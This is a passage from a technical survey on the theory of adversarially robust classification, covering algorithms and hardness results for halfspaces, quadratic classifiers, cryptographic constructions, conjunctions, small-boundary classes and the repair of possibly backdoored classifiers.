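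The next table compares the algorithms. The boundary volumes are for L_2 perturbations of radius r.

| Learner | Inputs | Error | Running time | Boundary volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | sub-Gaussian log-concave | opt + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) | no guarantee |
| Lange and Vasilyan | sub-Gaussian log-concave | opt + O(ε) | d^Õ(1/ε²) | O(r + ε) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2021 | Gaussian | opt + ε | d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶) | at most 0.8r |
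| Tikhonov and Vasilyan | Gaussian | opt + ε | d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5) | at most 0.8r |

The two proper learners rely on the data being Gaussian. For other sub-Gaussian log-concave inputs, such as the uniform distribution on a cube, Lange and Vasilyan knew of no proper learner that achieves error opt + ε without taking time exponential in d. Their corrected polynomial is therefore still useful for those inputs. A version of it also works for other classes with small boundaries, as the next section explains.

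### Why the exponent 1/ε² is hard to improve

*The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) shows that statistical query algorithms cannot do much better than polynomial regression. The proof uses the same linear programming duality as the lower bound for smoothed learning. For Gaussian inputs, the proof gives a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε²) on the complexity.

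The SQ bound doesn't rule out faster algorithms of other kinds. The evidence against efficient algorithms of any kind comes from Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers widely believe to be hard. The input is a list of random integer vectors x, each paired with a number. The solver must decide whether these numbers are random or equal ⟨x, s⟩ plus a little noise, modulo some q, for a secret vector s.

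In 2023, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren turned this into a problem about labels on Gaussian inputs. A secret direction divides the space into parallel stripes of equal width, and the labels alternate from stripe to stripe. If LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these labels from coin flips. Yet some halfspace predicts them slightly better than guessing. Two parallel halfspaces with boundaries at opposite edges of one stripe differ only on that stripe, where every label is the same, so their errors differ by the fraction of inputs in the stripe. For a central stripe of width 0.1, this is about 4%, so one of the halfspaces or its opposite has an error of at most about 48%. A learner with ε = 0.01 would then find a classifier with an error of at most about 49%, which would distinguish the labels from coin flips.

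At least one of the two halfspaces has a nonzero threshold, so the proof does not cover learners that only compete with homogeneous halfspaces. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) covers them. It uses the halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin and is perpendicular to the secret direction. On the positive side of this boundary, the stripes alternate between positive and negative, starting with a positive one. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the origin, so each positive stripe contains slightly more inputs than the negative stripe after it. The other side is the mirror image with the labels reversed. For stripes of width 0.1, these small differences again lower the halfspace's error from 50% to about 48%.

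Both papers conclude that, if LWE takes nearly exponential time, learning requires time of about

d^Ω(1/(ε√log d)^α) for every constant α < 2,

when ε is somewhat below 1/√log d and not extremely small. Ignoring constants, at d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 the exponent is close to 1,100, compared with 10,000 for polynomial regression. The earlier bound for general algorithms, based on a different assumption, had an exponent of order log(1/ε), or about 5.

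The lower bounds also apply to robust learners. A learner with robust risk OPT_r + ε has ordinary error at most opt + 0.8r + ε, so the SQ bound gives a complexity of at least d^Ω(1/(r + ε)²). When r is at most of order ε, this matches the upper bound's dependence on d, so robust learning is essentially no harder than accurate learning.

### Polynomial time at a larger error

If an error of C · opt + ε is acceptable for some constant C, a learner can run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Tikhonov and Vasilyan note that the best such algorithms for Gaussian inputs already return halfspaces, so their output has a boundary volume of at most 0.8r. The private version by Racca and colleagues needs about d/ε² examples when the privacy requirement is not too strict. Polynomial-time learners with this kind of error guarantee also exist for homogeneous halfspaces with log-concave inputs.

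The constant can be close to 1. For homogeneous halfspaces and Gaussian inputs, the 2021 paper on proper learning also gives an algorithm with error (1 + δ) · opt + ε that runs in polynomial time for every fixed δ > 0. If the best halfspace has an error of 1%, for example, δ = 0.1 guarantees an error of at most 1.1% + ε. This is consistent with the lower bounds because their hard examples have opt close to 1/2. When opt is 48%, a factor of 1.05 allows an error above 50%.

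Huang and Juba cite a 2020 result that, even for Gaussian inputs, the factor for methods that minimize a convex loss must grow at least like √log(1/opt). The algorithms with a constant factor therefore have to do more than the logistic version of adversarial training.

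## Beyond halfspaces: when robustness itself makes learning harder

With clean labels and a separation oracle for the perturbation set, a learner can find a robust halfspace in polynomial time, because the solutions form a convex set and a certifier can quickly check each candidate. For polynomial classifiers the solutions still form a convex set, but checking a candidate can be intractable.

### Quadratic classifiers

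A quadratic classifier, or degree-2 polynomial threshold function, outputs the sign of

p(x) = Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ bᵢxᵢ + c.

Without an adversary, learning a degree-2 polynomial threshold function from clean labels is no harder than learning a halfspace. The score p(x) is linear in the coefficients of p, so a linear program can find them. In 100 dimensions, p has 5,151 coefficients.

Certifying robustness against an L_∞ adversary requires maximizing a quadratic polynomial over a cube. To see why this is hard, take a graph with vertices 1 to d and let q(x) be minus the sum of xᵢxⱼ over its edges. With one more coordinate z, consider the classifier sign(q(x) − z) at the point x = 0, z = 2γ, labeled −. The adversary lowers z to γ and sets each xᵢ to γ or −γ. An edge adds γ² to the score if its endpoints have opposite signs and subtracts γ² otherwise. The best attack therefore splits the vertices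 into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut. In a cycle of five vertices, at most four of the five edges can run between the groups, so the maximum of q is 3γ². The classifier is robust at this point exactly when 3γ² < γ, or γ < 1/3.

Awasthi and colleagues avoid this problem by using an approximate check. Their algorithm fixes a unit vector u₀ and replaces each number xᵢ with a vector uᵢ of length at most γ. Each product xᵢxⱼ becomes ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩, and each linear term xᵢ becomes ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of convex program solvable in polynomial time. Ordinary numbers are a special case of these vectors, so the program's optimum is at least as high as the best attack's score. If the optimum is too low to change the label, no attack of size γ can change it.

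Otherwise the algorithm turns the vectors back into numbers. It draws a Gaussian vector g perpendicular to u₀ and sets

xᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ + ⟨uᵢ, g⟩.

The average of xᵢxⱼ over g is ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩, so the average score equals the program's optimum. A random draw scores at least this high with constant probability. But each xᵢ is a random number with standard deviation up to γ, and the largest of these d numbers is of order γ√(log d). The algorithm therefore either proves that no attack of size γ exists or finds one of size O(√log d) · γ.

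The learner for halfspaces also works with an approximate attack like this one, but it guarantees robustness only at a smaller radius. If some quadratic classifier is robust at radius γ, the learner returns one that is robust at radius γ/O(√log d). For 784 pixels, the radius shrinks by a factor of about four.

Some loss seems unavoidable, because maximizing a quadratic polynomial over a cube is hard to approximate within some small power of log d, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial. To extend this to learning, Awasthi and colleagues needed more than one hard point, because a constant classifier is robust on a single example. They built about d² labeled points that a quadratic classifier can fit only if it is close to an intended polynomial, q(x) − z. For each pair of coordinates, some points force the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ to have the right sign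 and be large enough, and others keep it from being too large.

They conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish data on which some quadratic classifier is robust at radius γ from data on which none is robust even at a radius smaller by a factor that is a power of log d. A second theorem keeps the radius at γ and shows that, for any ε below 1/4, it is hard to distinguish data on which some quadratic classifier has zero robust error from data on which every quadratic classifier has robust error above ε.

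Both theorems rule out a learner that either returns a robust quadratic classifier or correctly reports that none exists. It is less clear whether they rule out a learner that only has to succeed when a robust classifier exists. Using such a learner to distinguish the two kinds of data would require checking whether its output is robust, which is the hard step. On the list of d² points, an algorithm could read the size of each coefficient from the points' coordinates and its sign from their labels, then return the intended polynomial without checking whether it is robust. That polynomial is robust if any quadratic classifier is, so the algorithm would succeed whenever a robust classifier exists. The list of points therefore proves only that learning with a certificate of robustness is hard. For halfspaces, the certifier already provides that certificate.

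Awasthi and colleagues also adapted their semidefinite program to attack neural networks with one hidden layer. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, it found adversarial examples for 244 of 800 images on which a standard gradient attack had failed, so that failure was poor evidence that the network was robust on those images. Each run of their attack took about 200 seconds.

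### Tasks built from cryptography

Cryptography provides tasks on which no efficient learner can be robust, whatever kind of classifier it returns. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) start from a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random string. Suppose the generator turns 500 random bits into 1,000. The positive examples are its outputs, and the negative examples are random 1,000-bit strings.

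A robust classifier exists because the outputs are rare. There are at most 2^500 of them, and each has at most 2^469 strings within 100 bit flips. All but a 2^(−31) fraction of random strings are therefore more than 100 flips from every output. A classifier that labels strings within 50 flips of an output "positive" and all others "negative" is right on nearly every example, even after an adversary flips any 50 bits.

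Bubeck and colleagues use a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognize, so that this classifier can be fast. In the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, the secret is the two prime factors of a large number N. The generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo N and outputs whether each one is odd or even. Recognizing the outputs without the factors would refute a standard assumption in cryptography.

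They then add one coordinate that contains the label. Ordinary learning becomes trivial, since a classifier can copy this coordinate. But the adversary can overwrite it, so the learner has to distinguish generator outputs from random strings, which no efficient learner can do noticeably better than by guessing.

In this construction, the secret lets a classifier recognize an exact output, but not one in which some bits have been flipped. The classifier would have to try undoing every possible set of flips, and there are about 10^85 ways to flip 50 bits out of 1,000. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that the efficient classifier tolerates only a constant number of flips, and that doing better appears to depend on an open question in number theory. They solve this problem with error-correcting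 codes.

An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string so that a decoder can recover the message even if some bits flip. The simplest code repeats each bit three times, and the decoder takes a majority vote within each triple. Better codes can correct any pattern of flips that affects at most a fixed fraction of the string.

Degwekar and colleagues combine such a code with a function F that depends on a secret key. For a random string s, the bit F(s) looks random to anyone without the key. Each input consists of the label followed by an encoding of s together with one more bit, which equals F(s) for positive examples and the opposite for negative ones. Someone who knows the key can ignore the first coordinate, decode the rest, compute F(s) and compare it with the extra bit. This classifier is fast and stays correct after an adversary flips an eighth of the bits. A learner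 without the key can only copy the first coordinate, which the adversary can flip.

This construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Almost all of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Under a stronger assumption, Degwekar and colleagues also build a task in which an efficient learner can generate realistic new examples of both classes but still can't classify perturbed ones.

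In another of their tasks, no efficient robust classifier exists, although a slow one does. The input contains the encoding of s and a label f(s), where f is a function that efficient algorithms can't predict on typical inputs. A classifier can easily read the label off the input, but once the adversary has changed the label, the only way to recover it is to decode s and compute f(s).

Computational limits can also constrain the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) attach a digital signature to each input. Adversarial examples still exist, but an efficient attacker cannot forge the signatures these examples require.

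### Are these tasks too artificial to matter?

One objection is that natural tasks, such as classifying photographs, don't have encrypted labels. Degwekar and colleagues make this objection precise by proving a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find, then one-way functions exist and can be built from the task. If the task also has certain natural properties, it gives a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if image classification led to new cryptography, so they suggest, as an optimistic reading, that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find it but hasn't been discovered yet.

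In the converse, however, a task counts as hard only if a single efficient attack defeats every efficient learner. A task need not yield any cryptography if each learner fails against a different attack, or if the attacks are hard to compute.

Quadratic classifiers partly answer the objection that the cryptographic tasks are contrived. Awasthi and colleagues note that those tasks leave open whether natural classes can be learned without any loss of radius, and they present their theorem as ruling this out for polynomials of degree 2 and higher. Quadratic classifiers involve no secret, and the entire class is easy to learn in the ordinary sense when labels are clean. But the d² training points are as contrived as an encrypted label, and the theorem shows only that certifying the result is hard. The easy check for halfspaces therefore doesn't extend even to quadratics, though robust quadratic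 classifiers may still be easy to find on realistic data.

### Conjunctions: a shortage of examples

A monotone conjunction is the AND of some of n yes-or-no features. It is also a halfspace, because the AND of k features is true exactly when their sum is more than k − ½. But Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that monotone conjunctions can be impossible to learn robustly from a reasonable number of examples.

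The result of Gourdeau and colleagues depends on a different definition of robust error, which compares the prediction at the perturbed point with that point's own true label instead of the label of x. Under this definition, if a perturbation turns a 3 into an 8, the classifier should answer 8.

Suppose the inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings and the adversary can flip ρ bits in each. Robust learning with polynomially many examples is possible if ρ is at most of order log n, and impossible if ρ grows faster than log n.

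For example, suppose n = 1,000, ρ = 50, and the hidden conjunction has 100 features. It is true on a fraction 2^(−100) of inputs, so a learner will see only negative examples. But on 54% of inputs, at least 50 of these features are already on, so the adversary can switch on the rest. A second conjunction with 100 other features would produce training data that look the same. Yet on 79% of inputs, the adversary can reach a point where one conjunction is true and the other is false. Any classifier is wrong about one of them at that point, so its robust error is at least 39% for at least one of the two conjunctions, however much computing time the learner has.

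With ρ = 5, this problem disappears. If the conjunction has 20 features or more, the adversary can make it true on at most about 2% of inputs, so a classifier that always outputs "no" has low robust error. If it has 19 or fewer, at least about one in 524,000 examples is positive. A learner with around eight million examples can then keep the features that are present in every positive example, which are usually exactly the right ones.

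The barrier disappears for every ρ when the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels. The learner starts from the all-ones string and switches off one feature at a time, keeping the others on. The label changes exactly when that feature belongs to the conjunction, so n queries identify the conjunction.

The barrier also disappears under the definition used for halfspaces, which compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the original label. In the example with ρ = 50, the classifier that always outputs "no" has almost no robust error, because almost every original label is negative, while the true conjunction has a robust error of 54%. The two definitions therefore rank these classifiers in opposite order. Comparing with the original label makes sense when perturbations are too small to change an input's true label, and the other definition makes sense when they can change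 it.

Without an assumption about the inputs, the definition of Gourdeau and colleagues is too strict for almost any class. Suppose the first two bits of every input are equal and the label is one of them. The learner cannot tell which one from any amount of data, but an adversary can flip one of the two bits so that they differ, and the correct label then depends on which bit it is. By a similar argument, even an adversary that can flip only one bit prevents learning from polynomially many examples for every class except trivial ones, which contain either a single classifier or two that disagree on every input.

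### Some classes are hard to learn without an adversary

Richer classes are often hard to learn even when nobody attacks them, which makes it difficult to say what robustness adds. One example is the class of intersections of k halfspaces. Patel and Vempala (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, study data in n dimensions that have clean labels and lie at distance at least ρ from the boundary, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. Their algorithm takes time

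2^O(√(n · log(1/ρ) · log k))

times a polynomial. It repeatedly draws a random halfspace from those that label a large sample of positive examples and a small sample of negative ones correctly, then combines the useful ones by boosting. When k and 1/ρ are polynomial in n, this matches the known cryptographic and statistical query lower bounds up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The algorithm guarantees only ordinary error, and since robust error is at least as large, a robust learner for this class can't be much faster.

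A fair test of how much harder robustness makes learning therefore needs a setting, such as Gaussian inputs, in which ordinary learning is manageable for many classes.

### All classifiers with a small boundary

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, consider every classifier whose boundary volume under Gaussian inputs is at most Kr for every radius r. For a halfspace, K is at most 0.8. The boundary need not be flat or have any particular formula. Let opt_K be the lowest ordinary error of any such classifier. For L_2 perturbations of radius r, their algorithm returns a classifier with error opt_K + ε and boundary volume O(Kr), in time

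d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

The second term in the exponent is the first multiplied by (Kr/ε)², so it is larger than the first only when the boundary volume Kr exceeds the accuracy ε. If K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second is 1 for r = 0.01, 100 for r = 0.1 and 2,500 for r = 0.5.

So for small r, a robust learner takes about as long as ordinary polynomial regression. The next table shows this case for several classes. The lower bounds apply to statistical query algorithms that only have to achieve low ordinary error.

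| Class | K | Running time if Kr ≤ ε | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | O(1) | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Ω(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | O(√log m) | d^Õ(log m/ε²) | d^Ω(log m/log log m + 1/ε²) |
| Any function of m halfspaces | O(m) | d^Õ(m²/ε²) | d^Ω(m²/ε²) |
| Convex sets | O(d^(1/4)) | d^Õ(√d/ε²) | 2^Ω(√d + log d/ε²) |

The 2025 algorithm for halfspaces could not have done this, because its corrector flips isolated labels. Suppose a classifier is positive only on a strip between two parallel planes r/100 apart. The strip has a small boundary volume, but every point in it looks isolated at scale r, so the corrector would relabel the whole strip negative.

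Lange and colleagues instead make the polynomial itself robust. With labels 0 and 1, the learner could look for a polynomial P that fits the labels and has a small range (highest value minus lowest) on most balls of radius r, then predict 1 when P(x) is above a random threshold between 0 and 1. The prediction can change within a ball only if the threshold falls between P's lowest and highest values there, so a small average range gives a small boundary volume. But the learner would have to maximize a high-degree polynomial over a ball, which is NP-hard, much like certifying a quadratic classifier over a cube.

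### An extra coordinate for the distance to the boundary

The solution is to fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one more input. The number a describes a shift of the boundary. For a true classifier f, define a function B(x, a) as follows:

- for a ≥ 0, B(x, a) = 1 if some point within distance a of x has the label 1;
- for a < 0, B(x, a) = 1 only if every point within distance |a| of x has the label 1.

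B(x, 0) equals f(x). The difference B(x, r) − B(x, −r) is 1 if x is within r of the boundary and 0 otherwise, so its average is the boundary volume of f.

The training data contain labels but no distances to the boundary, so they provide information about Q only at a = 0. A condition on the slopes of Q supplies the rest:

‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖₂ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a.

It requires Q to increase with a at least as fast as it can change with x in any direction. If y is within distance r of x, going from (y, 0) to (x, r) raises a by r and moves the input by at most r. The increase from raising a is at least as large as any loss from moving the input, so Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). Similarly, Q(y, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r). Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) therefore bound Q(·, 0) on the whole ball of radius r around x, and the learner never has to search the ball.

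For example, let f be the halfspace x ≥ 0 on a line, and smooth its jump to get Q(x, a) = Φ((x + a)/0.1), where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. Its slopes in x and a are equal, so the condition holds. For r = 0.1, the bounds at x = 0 are 0.16 and 0.84, so a random threshold falls between them 68% of the time. At x = 0.3, the bounds are 0.977 and almost 1, so it falls between them about 2% of the time. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, this probability is at most 8%, which is the boundary volume of the halfspace.

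The learner therefore minimizes the average of |Q(x, 0) − y| subject to two constraints. The average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) must be O(Kr), and the average squared violation of the slope condition must be tiny. Both constraints are convex in the coefficients of Q.

The constraint allows small violations because a polynomial can only approximate B. But a violation that is small on average could still be large at some points, which would invalidate the bounds there. The learner therefore averages Q over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in all d + 1 coordinates, and applies both the label fit and the range constraint to the smoothed polynomial. Noise around two nearby points covers much of the same region, so a tiny violation around x limits the violation everywhere in the ball, up to a factor of about e^(r²/σ²). This factor is 2.7 when r = σ and about 8,100 when r = 3σ.

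These requirements determine the running time. Smoothing changes a classifier with profile K by about Kσ on average, so σ can be at most of order ε/K. Cutting off the smoothed B at degree k leaves a squared violation of order e^(−σ²k/2), up to a factor of 1/σ². It must be below about e^(−2r²/σ²) to cancel the growth within the ball. Up to logarithms, the degree is then

1/σ² + r²/σ⁴,

which gives the exponent in the theorem.

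### From the polynomial to a classifier

Like the 2025 algorithm, this one mixes a few random thresholds. Three are enough because it only has to control two quantities, the error and the boundary volume.

The learner combines the three thresholds into one classifier by cutting the space into at most 25 parallel strips along the first coordinate and using one threshold in each strip. A theorem about dividing a line fairly guarantees that the cuts can be placed so that each threshold's strips contain the intended share of the inputs it misclassifies and of the inputs where its label might change. Unlike the 2025 algorithm, which cut along a random direction, the new one doesn't need very high dimension for its guarantee to hold.

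Lange and colleagues credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with two of these ideas, the extra coordinate and the argument for the strips.

The algorithm is even less practical than polynomial regression. The 24 cuts and the slack in the bounds alone add about 25r to the guaranteed boundary volume, so the guarantee is informative only when r is below 0.04. Searching for the cuts takes time proportional to the 25th power of the number of examples used, which is 10^100 for 10,000 examples.

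Learning such a broad class requires an assumption about the inputs. Suppose the inputs are exponentially many points that are all far apart. Every labeling of these points is robust, so the labels of some give no information about the others, and a learner may need exponentially many examples. Halfspaces avoid this problem because they can produce only a limited number of labelings. The theorem would also extend to non-Gaussian distributions that are strongly log-concave with variance 1 in every direction, if a polynomial approximation result that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026 holds.

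### Repairing a classifier someone else trained

A buyer can use the same algorithm to replace a classifier from an untrusted supplier. The buyer labels fresh Gaussian inputs with the supplied classifier and trains a new classifier on them. Even if the supplied classifier contains a backdoor, the new one has boundary volume O(Kr), so small perturbations rarely change the new classifier's output. If the supplied classifier is close to one with a small boundary, the new classifier also mostly agrees with the supplied one.

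In *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026) study a version of this problem that makes no assumption about the inputs. Their example is a bank that buys a model for approving loans and worries that applicants could exploit a backdoor or use adversarial examples. The bank can query the model at any point and has samples of real applications. As Lange and colleagues describe the task, an efficient algorithm must either reject the model or return a corrected one that is close to it and has a small boundary volume. It must not reject a model that has the small boundary its supplier promised.

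This generality reduces the radius at which the model is robust. If the promise holds at radius r, the corrected model is robust only at radius r/√d, where d is the input dimension. For d = 784, that radius is 28 times smaller. According to Lange and colleagues, Zampetakis and colleagues show that no method can avoid this loss, up to logarithmic factors.

Randomized smoothing suggests where the factor comes from. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate moves a point by about σ√d. If the boundary is at distance r, the noise starts to cross it once σ exceeds about r/√d. A majority vote over noisy copies of the point is therefore robust only to perturbations of size about r/√d.

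The learner for Gaussian inputs keeps the full radius r and loses only a constant factor in the boundary volume, but it requires the target classifier to have a small boundary volume at every radius. In the general setting, the corrected model may also disagree with the original on a fraction of inputs that depends on the bound on the boundary volume. Closer agreement requires a more regular boundary and a limit on the radius.
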